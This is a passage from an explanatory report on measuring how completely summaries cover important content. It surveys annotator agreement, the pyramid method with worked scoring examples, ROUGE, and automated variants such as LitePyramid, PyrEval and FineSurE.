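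In *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, Zeldes and Lin (2025) point out that people asked directly what is important can disagree because they have different knowledge, biases and ideas of what importance means. Their annotators instead marked which people and things a given summary mentioned, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.98). The five summaries still reflect their writers' preferences, but using several reduces the effect of one writer's odd choice, as in the pyramid method.

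### Why annotators wrote the key points first

A judge who rates a summary's completeness from 1 to 5 still needs an idea of what the summary should contain. In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators rate machine-written summaries of interviews and city council meetings, each about one topic from the conversation. The annotators' idea of what an ideal summary should include shifted with the summaries they had just read, so the order of the summaries affected the ratings. Annotators then had to revise earlier ratings, which they were reluctant to do, and the researchers considered the results unreliable.

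They replaced the scale with a procedure in three steps:

1. The annotator reads the conversation and writes down the key points that an ideal summary of the topic should include.
2. For each summary, the annotator marks which key points it contains.
3. The completeness score is the number of key points the summary contains divided by the total number.

The list of key points is a content plan, and the annotators still needed one when they used a rating scale. This supports the claim that checking for omissions requires most of the work of writing. Without their own plan, the annotators took their standard partly from the summaries they were judging. Suppose an annotator reads five summaries of the pump report and none of them mentions the speed limit. The annotator may come to regard the seal, the vibration and the delivery date as a complete account and rate all five highly. A sixth summary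 that includes the limit would show that the earlier ratings were too generous. The risk is greatest when all the summaries have the same gap, which is plausible if similar models wrote them.

Tang and colleagues describe this problem from experience but give no figure for how far the ratings shifted. Their procedure doesn't resolve disagreement about which points matter. They found it impractical to merge key points from several people, so one annotator wrote each list. The standard therefore stays the same from one summary to the next, but it reflects only one person's judgment.

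The completeness check was also the faster of the annotators' two tasks, taking an average of 24 minutes for one topic and its five summaries. The other task took 36 minutes. For that one, annotators checked every summary sentence against the conversation, explained any errors, judged how central the topic was and rated whether the summaries kept to it. In the completeness check, annotators only had to consider one topic and could use the same list of key points for all five summaries, but someone checking a single summary of a whole record has neither advantage.

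Annotators also disagreed about factual accuracy, with a kappa of 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the council meetings, mainly because some marked sentences as factually wrong for other reasons, such as the summary being incomplete. The researchers found these mistakes by reading the annotators' written explanations, and corrected them. A line in the source can settle a dispute about a fact, but not always one about relevance, and agreement on whether a summary kept to its topic was harder to improve. After several rounds of feedback and a reduction from five grades to two, kappa was still only 0.25 for the interviews and 0.37 for the meetings.

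### Models as judges of importance

Language models' ratings of importance also differ. Fox and colleagues had models grade details from medical consultations, and two models without a rubric agreed at a kappa of only 0.177, while two with a written rubric reached 0.662. However, the models and details also differed between the two comparisons. The models without a rubric were successive generations from one family and graded 171 matched details, while those with one came from different families and graded 683. One might expect models from the same family to agree more, so the change of models probably doesn't explain the higher kappa, but the change of details might.

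Within one model family, grades given with the rubric agreed with grades given without it at a kappa of only 0.39. The rubric therefore changed the verdicts as well as making the grading steadier, and both models graded more severely with it.

Two clinicians also applied the rubric, to 32 findings in all. They matched the study's grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away. The scale has only three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral), which makes this agreement less reassuring. The clinicians graded different findings, so the result doesn't show how often they would agree with each other.

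*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares models with 18 human experts. The experts rated the importance of questions that summaries in their field typically answer, such as what treatment a medical trial tested. The table gives the average rank correlation between experts, which is 1 if they rank the questions in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

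| Type of text | Number of experts | Correlation between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 5 | 0.60 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 3 | 0.46 |
| Related-work sections in language-technology papers | 5 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections in astrophysics papers | 5 | 0.16 |

The experts' reasons help explain the low figures. Two astrophysicists gave a study's broader context the lowest rating because expert readers could supply it themselves, while another rated it 4 out of 5. They may have disagreed more about who would read the summary than about the paper.

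The order of importance implied by a model's summaries was very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. When the researchers asked models to rate the same questions directly, the average correlation between runs was 0.45. Neither measure matched the experts' ratings well. The average correlation with those ratings was 0.32 for the models' direct ratings and 0.24 for the importance implied by their summaries. For example, all three physicians gave a trial's statistically significant results the top rating of 5. The models rated these results at 4.0, but the importance implied by their summaries was only 2.5 on the same scale.

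The match between models and experts was weak even for the types of text on which the experts agreed most, so disagreement among the experts doesn't fully explain the mismatch. The study doesn't treat the experts' ratings as a gold standard, since what people include when they write a summary may differ from what they rate as important. Newer models may do better. Still, a model can select content very consistently without selecting what its readers would want.

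### Costly to work out, or no single right answer?

Agreement may be low because there is one best selection, but finding it takes more time or knowledge than people have. It may also be low because several selections are equally good, in which case even careful experts with unlimited time would choose differently.

The studies don't fully separate these causes, because none of them gave people much more time and tested whether their choices converged. Resnick's finding that people disagree with their own earlier choices fits both explanations, since a person may be careless or may have no reason to prefer one good sentence over another. The Fortuyn summaries suggest that the answer depends on the fact. Every writer included the murder, and a summary without it would be wrong. It is much less clear that a summary needs a fact that a third of the writers chose.

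If the only difficulty with salience is that it takes a lot of work to determine, the claim that checking takes most of the work of writing holds in full. If several plans are acceptable, a checker must decide whether the summary satisfies at least one of them, rather than find a single correct plan. Call the acceptable plans *P*₁, …, *P*ₘ, where each plan is a set of facts, and let *C* be the set of facts that the summary covers. The summary has no omissions if *P*ᵢ ⊆ *C* for at least one *i*.

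Suppose two plans for the pump summary are acceptable, {4, 7, 9, 10} and {4, 7, 8, 10}. The operators need to know that the repair must wait, and they can learn this from either the delivery date or the lack of a spare. A summary can therefore omit one of these, but omitting the speed limit is a fault under both plans.

Certifying the summary is harder. A checker who looked only for the facts common to both plans would pass a summary with facts 3, 4, 7 and 10, which gives the running hours but leaves out both the delivery date and the lack of a spare. To catch this, the checker has to know that the summary needs at least one of facts 8 and 9. Because a summary can be right in several ways, some complaints about omissions are unfair, but the checker still has to understand what the summary needs.

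### What a written purpose or rubric fixes

A written purpose states who will read the summary and what they will use it for. If two supervisors were told to include what the operators need to run the pump safely until the repair, both would choose facts for the operators, instead of one choosing them for the stores clerk.

Shared conventions can also lead people to agree. Physicians said they rated a trial's main treatment so highly partly because it belongs to PICO, a standard scheme for describing trials by their patients, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* suggests that such conventions may explain the higher agreement on medical trials and meetings. It advises people who use models for summaries to consider telling the model which content has priority.

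A rubric goes further by giving rules for grading individual facts. It can specify in advance whether an operating restriction matters more than routine maintenance. Somebody still has to apply it to every fact in the source, although a model can now do much of that work cheaply. If the rubric classes more facts as critical than the summary has room for, the checker still has to rank them.

High agreement under a rubric also doesn't prove that the rubric is right. If the rubric classed all information about spare parts as peripheral, two graders could agree that the lack of a spare bearing doesn't matter, even in a week when the delivery had fallen through.

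## How does the pyramid method score coverage, and how stable are its scores?

If competent people choose different facts, no single person's summary is a fair standard for everyone else's. The pyramid method collects summaries from several people and counts how many include each fact. Its inventors were dissatisfied with how coverage was scored at the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly comparison of summarizing systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2001.

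### One reference summary and a percentage

Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, describe the conference's procedure as it stood in 2003:

1. A person reads a set of about ten news articles and writes a 100-word summary of them, called the model.
2. Software divides the model into units of roughly a clause, and the summary under test into sentences.
3. For each unit of the model, a judge marks every sentence of the tested summary that expresses at least part of it.
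4. The judge decides how much of the unit's meaning the marked sentences express together, choosing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.
5. The coverage score is the average of these percentages.

The person who writes the model summary decides alone which content is important. If that person leaves out the pump's speed limit, no tested summary can lose marks for omitting it.

Judges found it hard to score coverage consistently. Nenkova and Passonneau report that judges matched their own earlier judgement in only 82% of cases, a figure that comes from Lin and Hovy's *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. Many systems copied the same sentences from an article, so a judge sometimes compared the same sentence with the same model unit more than once and gave it different scores. The 82% covers only summaries of single articles, where the scores conflicted in 18% of 5,921 judgements. For summaries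 of several articles, the share was 7.6%. The 82% also dates from 2001, when judges chose among five labels from "none" to "all". NIST replaced the labels with percentages the next year.

The choice of model summary matters even more than such slips suggest. Harman and Over tested it at NIST in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, using 20 sets of articles from 2001. One person scored each system's 50-word summary against two different models, both written by other people. On average, the two scores differed by 47.8% of the higher one. In a set about crashes of American military aircraft, one model makes general remarks on how often crashes happen and how the press covers them, while the other lists crashes by year and type of aircraft. A system that produced a careful list would score well against the second model but badly against the first.

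Changing the judge had a similar effect. When Harman and Over kept the same model summary and had three more people score each 50-word summary against it, the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 47.6%. In 2003, four people each wrote a model summary and scored the summaries against their own, and the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 69.1%.

Even so, the ranking of the systems changed little once Harman and Over averaged over many sets of articles. Systems' typical scores under different model summaries, judges or both had correlations between 0.64 and 0.90. Harman and Over conclude that the procedure can compare systems on average but is unreliable for any one set of articles. This seriously limits its use for finding omissions, because a complaint about an omission is always about one particular source.

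### Building a pyramid

The pyramid method changes both parts of the procedure. It replaces the single model with several reference summaries, and it replaces the percentage with a yes-or-no question about each content unit. Annotators build the pyramid as follows:

1. Several people read the same source and write summaries of the same length.
2. An annotator looks for similar sentences in different summaries, then narrows each match down to the words that express the same thing.
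3. The annotator gives each shared piece of content a label in plain words. This is a content unit.
4. The annotator divides whatever occurs in only one summary into clauses, and each clause becomes a unit as well.
5. Each unit receives a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it.

Nenkova and Passonneau illustrate this with one sentence from each of four summaries of news articles about the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. All four sentences contain the accusation against two Libyans, although three use the word "indicted" and one uses "accused", so the accusation is one unit with a weight of 4. Three sentences date the indictment to 1991, so the date is another unit with a weight of 3. The rest of the content, including that Libya sheltered the suspects for ten years, contributes to nine further units.

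Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, print a complete pyramid for four summaries about a crisis at Philippine Airlines. Like van Halteren and Teufel, the annotators split a piece of content only where the summaries differ. All four summaries mention that the airline owed more than two billion dollars, and three add that it could not repay the money, so the annotators made two units.

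This pyramid has 35 units: 2 with a weight of 4, 6 with a weight of 3, 12 with a weight of 2 and 15 with a weight of 1. The method is named for the shape the units form when stacked with the heaviest on top. The top two are the debt and a shutdown of the airline. The bottom units are details that only one writer chose, such as the chairman's support for the country's president in an election.

The list grows as more people write summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 units in four 100-word summaries and about 60 in ten. Longer summaries of larger sources vary more in content. For the 2005 conference, people wrote 250-word summaries, each covering about 30 articles. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues built each pyramid from seven of these summaries, and a typical one had 120 units. On average, 73 of the 120 occurred in only one summary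 and 2 in all seven.

### Two scores from one pyramid

To score a new summary, an annotator goes through the pyramid and marks the units that the summary expresses. The weights of those units add up to

*D* = Σ *i* · *D*ᵢ,

where *D*ᵢ is the number of units of weight *i* in the summary. Content that is not in the pyramid has a weight of zero.

This sum means little until we compare it with the best possible one. An ideal summary with *X* units takes the heaviest units first and moves down a level only when it has used up the level above. Let |*T*ᵢ| be the number of units in the pyramid with weight *i*, and let *n* be the highest weight. The ideal sum is

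Max(*X*) = Σ *i* · |*T*ᵢ| + *j* · (*X* − Σ |*T*ᵢ|),

where both sums run from *i* = *j* + 1 to *n*, and *j* is the lowest weight that the ideal summary has to use.

The *original* pyramid score is *D* / Max(*X*), where *X* is the number of units in the summary being scored. The *modified* score uses the same formula, but *X* is the average number of units in the reference summaries.

Suppose four supervisors each summarize the pump report, using six facts on average, and their summaries give this pyramid:

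| Weight | Facts from the report |
|---|---|
| 4 | vibration above the limit (7), speed limit (10) |
| 3 | inspection on 3 March (1), new shaft seal (4), no spare bearing (8), delivery on 17 March (9) |
| 2 | oil change (6) |
| 1 | running hours (3), length of the work (12) |

An ideal summary with four units contains both facts of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, so Max(4) = 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. There are six ways to choose the two facts of weight 3, and all six resulting summaries get the same score. The references average six units in length, and Max(6) = 20.

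Now take a summary that reports the vibration, the new seal, the oil change and the running hours. Their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. The original score is 10/14 = 0.71 and the modified score is 10/20 = 0.50. Other summaries show how the two scores behave:

| Content of the summary | Sum of weights | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
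| Facts 4, 7 and 9, and the invented coupling bolts | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Facts 6, 7 and 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Fact 7 only | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Facts 1, 4, 7 and 10 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The original score behaves like precision, the share of what a system returns that is worth having. A summary that mentions only the vibration gets full marks because its one unit has the highest weight, so the score can't test for omissions. It does penalize additions in a way. The summary that mentions the coupling bolts would have scored 10/11 = 0.91 without them, because they count as a fourth unit with no weight.

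The modified score behaves like recall, the share of relevant content that a system returns, and it comes much closer to measuring omissions. But three summaries in the table score 0.50, and only one of them mentions the speed limit. Missing one fact of weight 4 can lower the score as much as missing several facts of lower weight. A reader needs the list of missing units to see what a summary left out. The pyramid supplies this list, which Nenkova and colleagues count among the method's advantages.

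The last row shows another limit. The summary contains both top facts and two of weight 3, so it is ideal for its length. But operators need to know about either the missing spare or the delivery date, and it mentions neither. The pyramid method weighs each unit separately, so it cannot express that one of two facts must be present. Nenkova and Passonneau list ignoring such dependencies as one of the method's drawbacks.

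The modified score also depends on how one calculates the average length of the references. Passonneau and colleagues' formula for the 2005 conference divides the number of different units in the pyramid by the number of reference summaries, which gives about 17 units. This counts a unit that occurs in all seven summaries only once, although it adds to the length of each. Dividing the total weight by seven instead gives 32 units per summary. For a pyramid with the average shape from that year, this would raise the ideal sum from 85 to about 125 and lower every score by roughly a third. Summaries of the same source would keep their ranking, but their absolute scores would change, so it is risky to read a score of 0.5 as meaning that a summary covers half of the important content.

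### Do different annotators get the same scores?

People make judgements both when they build a pyramid and when they match new summaries against it, and either step could go wrong.

Nenkova and Passonneau, who invented the method, each built a pyramid independently for the Philippine Airlines summaries. One found 33 units and the other 37. Their agreed version had 35 units, and they had matched exactly on the content and weight of 21 of them. They contradicted each other on only two, and most of their other disagreements were about whether to split a unit. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for the two codings, calculated by treating every word as an item that the annotator assigns to a unit and giving partial credit for units that overlap.

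They then scored the four summaries with each person's pyramid and with the agreed one. The scores barely changed for three summaries and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 for the fourth. The three sets of scores did not differ significantly, though a test on only four summaries was unlikely to detect a small difference. The two annotators had also designed the method together, which should have made agreement easier.

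Later tests used other people. In *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, Passonneau (2006) examined five pairs of pyramids whose annotators had worked independently. She argues that no fixed level of agreement is good enough for every purpose, and that researchers should check whether a different annotator would change the results they care about. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues describe such a check. Different people scored the same summaries using different pyramids, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly.

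Conditions for the matching step were harder at the 2005 conference, where volunteers from the competing research groups did it without training and under time pressure. For six of the 20 topics, two people independently matched all 27 summaries against the same pyramid. Nenkova and colleagues report alphas between 0.49 and 0.68. These again include partial credit, this time for cases where both annotators found a unit but counted it a different number of times.

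Van Halteren and Teufel had agreed more closely when they matched factoids to summaries. Nenkova and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how decisions were counted. Teufel and van Halteren counted every pairing of a factoid with a sentence as a separate decision, which produces thousands of decisions per summary. In the 2005 analysis, the annotator makes one decision per unit for the whole summary, or 88 to 171 per summary depending on the pyramid. Nenkova and colleagues consider their own figures more realistic. The volunteers' lack of training probably also contributed to the gap.

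Annotators agreed more on the scores than on the individual decisions. Across the six topics, the correlation between two annotators' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for the original score and from 0.78 to 0.95 for the modified one. Scores can agree more than decisions because different errors can cancel out. If one annotator finds two units of weight 2 and another instead finds a single unit of weight 4, the summary gets the same sum from both. Scores can therefore be stable even when annotators disagree considerably about which facts the summary contains, and someone looking for omissions needs to know which facts are there.

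Two annotators' modified scores for the same summary differed by 0.056 on average. Nenkova and colleagues regard differences below 0.06 as too small to mean anything, but they derived that threshold from summaries written by people, which usually scored above 0.5. The automatic systems of 2005 had average modified scores between 0.06 and 0.20. A difference of 0.056 on one summary is two fifths of that range, so the system comparisons relied on averaging over 20 topics.

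Annotators had the most trouble with content that was not in the pyramid. The original score depends on the total number of units in the summary, so annotators must divide this content into units too, and many reported being unsure how to do it. The modified score does not require this step. The organizers used only the modified score in 2006.

### How many reference summaries are enough?

Nenkova and Passonneau studied this with three sets of articles from the 2003 conference. Each set came with four summaries, and they collected six more for each from students with strong verbal skills. They could then score each of a set's ten summaries against pyramids built from any selection of the other nine.

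With only one reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference. In the example that Nenkova and colleagues plot, the score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8.

The researchers then compared how each smaller pyramid and the pyramid built from nine summaries scored pairs of summaries. They counted two summaries as equal if their scores differed by less than 0.06. A smaller pyramid was in error if it showed a difference between equal summaries, missed a real difference, or gave the worse summary a higher score.

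| References in the pyramid | Finds a difference between equal summaries | Misses a real difference | Prefers the worse summary | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 19% | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 4% |

The first column of errors gives the share among pairs that are equal under nine references, and the next two give the share among pairs that differ. With four references, there were no outright reversals, and with five, the total error rate was 10%. Nenkova and Passonneau therefore recommend four or five reference summaries as a balance between effort and reliability, though elsewhere in the paper they say five or more are needed. When they ranked five summaries at once, the ranking from a single reference had an average correlation of 0.41 with the ranking from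 nine, compared with 0.87 for four references.

These error rates make the method look somewhat more stable than it is. The nine summaries used as the standard include the ones in the smaller pyramid, so the results have to converge as the smaller pyramid grows. A second, independent group of nine writers might have disagreed with the first. The data also come from only three sets of news articles, with summaries of 100 words.

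The Philippine Airlines set is one example of scoring with three references. Each of the four original summaries received one score from a pyramid of the other three and another from a pyramid of all nine remaining summaries. The middle column gives each summary's average score over every possible pyramid of three.

| Summary | The other three originals | Average over all groups of three | All nine others |
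|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| I | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The order is completely reversed. This isn't quite the kind of reversal that the error table counts, because each summary is scored against a slightly different pyramid, one that excludes the summary itself. The change is still large, given that the summaries stayed the same. The middle column suggests that the problem came mostly from the particular group of writers, since most groups of three would have given summary A a much lower score than 0.76.

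Summary A's score fell from 0.76 to 0.52, which Nenkova and Passonneau attribute to four missing facts. The summary didn't say that the airline had negotiated with Cathay Pacific for help, that the talks had collapsed, that this was partly because the airline refused to cut jobs, or that the country's president had brokered the agreement that ended the strike. All four were already in the pyramid of three references, but their weights were low, so a checker using it would have noticed that they were missing and dismissed them as minor. With nine references, they were among the highest-weighted facts that the summary lacked.

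Teufel and van Halteren concluded that a stable evaluation takes 20 to 30 summaries, more than the recommended five. Nenkova and colleagues explain that the two groups set different standards. Teufel and van Halteren wanted rankings from different groups of references to correlate at above 0.95, however small the differences in score. Suppose six systems score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with one pyramid, and the same six numbers in reverse order with another. The correlation between the rankings is −1, but by the 0.06 rule all six systems are equally good under both pyramids.

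Neither standard concerns the weight of a single fact, which matters most for judging an omission. Single weights stabilize much more slowly than total scores as references are added. If half of all competent writers would include a certain fact, five of them will give it a weight of 4 or 5 about 19% of the time, and a weight of 0 or 1 just as often. A fact that 30% of writers would include will be missing from a pyramid of five references about 17% of the time. Errors like these partly cancel out across the dozens of units in a total score, but they can't cancel out when judging whether one particular fact should have been in the summary.

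### Telling systems apart

In 2005, the pyramid method scored human summaries well above machine summaries. The two human summarizers at the conference had average modified scores of 0.48 and 0.46, more than twice the best system's 0.20. Even these competent summarizers scored only about half as high as an ideal summary would, because they left out much of the weighted content. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a summary is defective.

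The method was less successful at separating the machines from each other. After Passonneau and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, almost the only significant result was that one system was worse than about half of the others. There were many more differences in 2006, even though the conference used only four references per topic. The number of systems that significantly outperformed a simple baseline rose from two to sixteen. Passonneau and colleagues credit better systems and better procedures, and they mention that the 2006 topics may also have been easier. For 2006, the organizers had written stricter rules for labelling and splitting units, given the annotators more practice, and had pairs of research groups check each other's work. The comparison between the years therefore doesn't show that four references are as good as seven.

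Topics affected scores at least as strongly as systems did. In 2006, the average score was 0.36 for articles about the Concorde and its crash in 2000, but only 0.07 for the hardest topic. One system that was middling overall produced one of the two best summaries of the Concorde articles, and one of the weakest systems was among the best four on a topic about former President Carter's international work. Like the procedure it replaced, the pyramid method therefore requires many topics to establish which system is better, and a system's average score is a poor guide to the quality of any one summary.

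NIST's judges also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each summary responded to the request for information. In 2005, the systems' average pyramid scores correlated with two judges' ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, about as well as the judges' ratings correlated with each other (0.83). The relationship was weaker for individual summaries. In 2006, pyramid scores differed between poor and adequate summaries but hardly between adequate and excellent ones. Summaries rated 1 for content had an average pyramid score of 0.13, while those rated 3, 4 and 5 averaged 0.20, 0.22 and 0.22.

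### Who does the work of deciding what matters?

The weights settle which facts matter, so an annotator who matches a summary against a pyramid only has to judge coverage.

The weights take a lot of human work to produce before anyone can score a machine-written summary. For each topic of the 2005 conference, nine people each read about 30 articles, some 22,000 words in all, and wrote a summary. Seven of the summaries went into the pyramid, and the other two were compared with the systems' summaries. Five annotators at Columbia University then built the 20 pyramids, and each also reviewed four built by a colleague.

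The method therefore supports the claim that checking for omissions takes most of the work of writing, because it makes the checker's task manageable by having people write the summary several times in advance. A checker could work from one reference summary instead of five or seven, but the error rates for single references show that the results would be less reliable, at least where no written purpose narrows the choice of facts.

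Each pyramid was used to score 27 summaries, which spread out the work of building it, as with the highlighted news articles. To check a single summary, a hospital would first need about five people to summarize the record, and could then use one of their summaries instead. Nenkova and Passonneau call building a pyramid laborious and say large-scale use would require at least partial automation. Researchers have since developed versions that use fewer reference summaries or match content automatically.

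Deciding the salience of each unit in advance still leaves a good deal of work. The 2005 annotators had a complete list of units and their weights, yet their agreement on which units a summary contained reached alphas of only 0.49 to 0.68. Part of the difficulty is that an annotator has to keep more than a hundred units in mind while reading a 250-word text, and most of those units occurred in only one reference. One annotator received a shorter pyramid without these weight-1 units. This annotator agreed with a careful colleague who had the full list about as well as two colleagues with the full list agreed with each other. A single annotator on a single topic is thin evidence, but it suggests that the many minor units add little to the consistency of the check.

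### Is frequency a good measure of importance?

The pyramid method weights each fact by how many writers included it, using that count as a measure of importance. Passonneau and Nenkova call frequency an indirect source of evidence and suggest that other methods, such as asking people to rate the source's content, might produce equally useful weights.

Counting how many writers include a fact has a considerable advantage over asking people to rate its importance, because a length limit forces the writers to choose between competing facts. Counting also limits the influence of any one person. In some evaluations of question-answering systems, an annotator marks each piece of information as vital or merely acceptable, and Nenkova and colleagues object that this classification is subjective and can differ from person to person.

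But writers include facts for reasons other than importance. Passonneau and colleagues compared heavy and light units in the 2006 pyramids and found that the heavy ones tend to be more general. On one topic, all four writers stated that exercise helps arthritis, while only one mentioned that a certain kind of knee surgery appears to reduce pain for unknown reasons. The light unit is more useful to a patient considering the operation.

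Heavy units also tend to make sense without the others. All four summaries of articles about the Russian submarine *Kursk* report that it sank in the Barents Sea, but only one adds that rescuers failed to dock in seven attempts because the escape hatch was too badly damaged. Any writer who explains the hatch has to mention the sinking, but not the reverse, so the sinking would outweigh the hatch even if every writer found the hatch more interesting. Likewise, Philippine Airlines' debt could not have weighed less than its inability to repay it. Part of a unit's weight reflects how many other facts depend on it. That is a good reason to include the unit, but it is separate from the unit's value to the reader.

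Counting also assumes that the writers are equally capable, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose only one of the four supervisors had seen a bearing fail at full speed, and only that supervisor's summary included the speed limit. The limit would have a weight of 1, the same as the fact that the work took three hours. A summary without the limit would score almost as high, although the supervisor who knew most about bearings was right to include it and the other three were wrong to leave it out. More references would not help if most supervisors have the same gap in their knowledge.

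Frequency is thus a better guide to what readers will expect in a summary than to which omissions could harm them. These are often the same in news, where several writers with similar knowledge serve a general audience, but they can differ in maintenance or medicine, where a decisive fact may be rare and technical.

The formulas would accept other weights. Nenkova and Passonneau chose the number of summaries as the most natural weight and note that the method doesn't depend on it. A factory could give every operating restriction a weight of 10, however many supervisors mentioned it. Someone would then have to judge how much harm omitting each unit could do, and two people might disagree, which is the problem that counting was supposed to avoid.

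## Can coverage be scored with fewer references, or by machine?

Scoring coverage with a pyramid takes three steps: deciding what a good summary should contain, usually by writing a reference; dividing that reference into content units; and matching the units to the summary being tested. Software can now do most of the dividing and matching, but few methods let it decide what a summary should contain. In the studies that test both, using a model to produce the units reduces reliability more than using one to do the matching.

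### Counting shared words

For years the usual shortcut was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. Software counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and researchers often report it as an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. A person still has to write the reference, but nobody has to divide it into units or match them. The weakness shows in two lines:

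> Reference: Do not run the pump above half speed until someone fits the new bearing.
>
> Summary: Keep the pump at 50% or slower pending the replacement part.

The summary is sound, but it shares only "pump" and two uses of "the" with the reference, so it scores 0.24. A summary that copied the reference without the words "Do not" would reverse the instruction and score 0.92.

Such rewording is common. In *Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method*, Harnly, Nenkova and colleagues quote five summaries of articles about a 1998 airliner crash off Nova Scotia. All five report that investigators had not established the cause. Two contain the phrase "has not been determined", but in another the investigators "remain unsure".

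### Automating the pyramid in stages

Harnly and colleagues automated only the matching, because they considered building a pyramid far more complex. Their program starts with a human-made pyramid. It divides each sentence of a new summary into phrases, assigns every phrase to the unit with the most similar wording, and keeps the division with the highest total similarity. For six human summarizers, the program's average scores correlated at 0.94 with manual pyramid scores, compared with 0.81 for the recall version of ROUGE-1. The 0.94 is probably optimistic, since the researchers tried 15 combinations of settings on the same six people and reported the best. The program also still relied on shared words, so it could miss a paraphrase that shared no words with the unit.

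LitePyramid, which Shapira and colleagues introduced in 2019, made the manual method simple enough for crowd workers. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes LitePyramid as dropping the merging and weighting of units. If three references mention the speed limit, the list contains it three times, which gives it extra weight without anyone counting. LitePyramid also tests only a sample of the units, which is enough to compare systems but may leave out the one fact that a particular summary lacks.

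PyrEval, also from 2019, builds the pyramid automatically. It splits the references into clauses, groups clauses with similar meanings, and weights the groups as in a manual pyramid. Lite3Pyramid, which Zhang and Bansal published in 2021, uses a language tool to find who did what to whom in each sentence and turns each finding into a short statement. A second model then predicts whether the summary implies each statement.

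The RoSE benchmark, published with *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, instead kept people in both steps. Annotators divide a reference into *atomic content units*, statements so small that splitting them further would not make them clearer. Other annotators then mark which units a summary contains. The simpler units allowed the researchers to collect annotations for about 22,000 summaries from 28 systems.

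| Method | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | write the references | compares words |
| Harnly and colleagues' program | write the references and build the pyramid | matches units |
| LitePyramid | write the references, write units and match them | – |
| PyrEval | write the references | builds the pyramid and matches units |
| Lite3Pyramid | write the references | writes units and matches them |
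| RoSE | write the references, write units and match them | – |

People write the references in every row, even for the methods usually called automatic, so someone has already decided which facts are worth including.

### Do the units have to be good?

Nawrath and colleagues tested how much carefully made units contribute. They used several methods to extract units from the same references, had one model judge which units each summary implied, and compared the resulting scores with human pyramid scores. The table gives the correlations for three collections of news summaries.

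| Units | Ranking systems (all three) | Single summaries, RealSumm | Single summaries, PyrXSum | Single summaries, TAC09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.95–0.99 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Lite3Pyramid's statements | 0.92–0.98 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93–0.97 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases of 3–5 words | 0.90–0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

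When comparing systems, even random phrases from the references give a correlation of at least 0.90, so a high system-level correlation is weak evidence that a method can identify which facts a summary contains.

For single summaries, good units help most when the references are short. A PyrXSum reference has about two sentences and five units, so scoring whole sentences leaves only two items to match, each containing several facts. In TAC09, the four references for each topic together have about 27 sentences and 32 units, so a sentence is already nearly as fine as a unit and splitting it gains little.

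The first row has an advantage because the human scores it is compared with come from the same human-written units. Part of the gap between people's units and GPT-4's may therefore come from GPT-4 dividing the reference differently, not worse. When Nawrath and colleagues had annotators rate the units directly, GPT-4's were about as good as people's. The researchers suspect that human units have some quality the ratings didn't measure.

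RealSumm and PyrXSum also have only one reference per article. A method can score well on them by matching people's judgments of which parts of that reference a summary covers, even if the reference is a poor selection of the article's content. Such results therefore can't show that one reference is enough. The pyramid studies found that scores from a single reference are unstable, and although automation has reduced the work of using each reference, it hasn't made the reference more representative.

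### Key facts from people and from a model

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for the matching. The model receives a summary with numbered lines and a list of *key facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. For each key fact, the model reports whether the summary implies it and, if so, in which lines. The completeness score is the share of key facts that the summary covers. As with a pyramid, the user also gets a list of the missing ones.

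They tested the method with GPT-4 on RealSumm, which contains 2,500 summaries from 25 systems, human-written key facts, and people's judgements of which summaries cover those facts. They also tested G-Eval, in which a model rates each summary as a whole.

| Scoring method | Correlation on single summaries | Correlation on ranking systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.91 |
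| FineSurE with people's key facts | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| FineSurE with model-written key facts | 0.57 | 0.91 |

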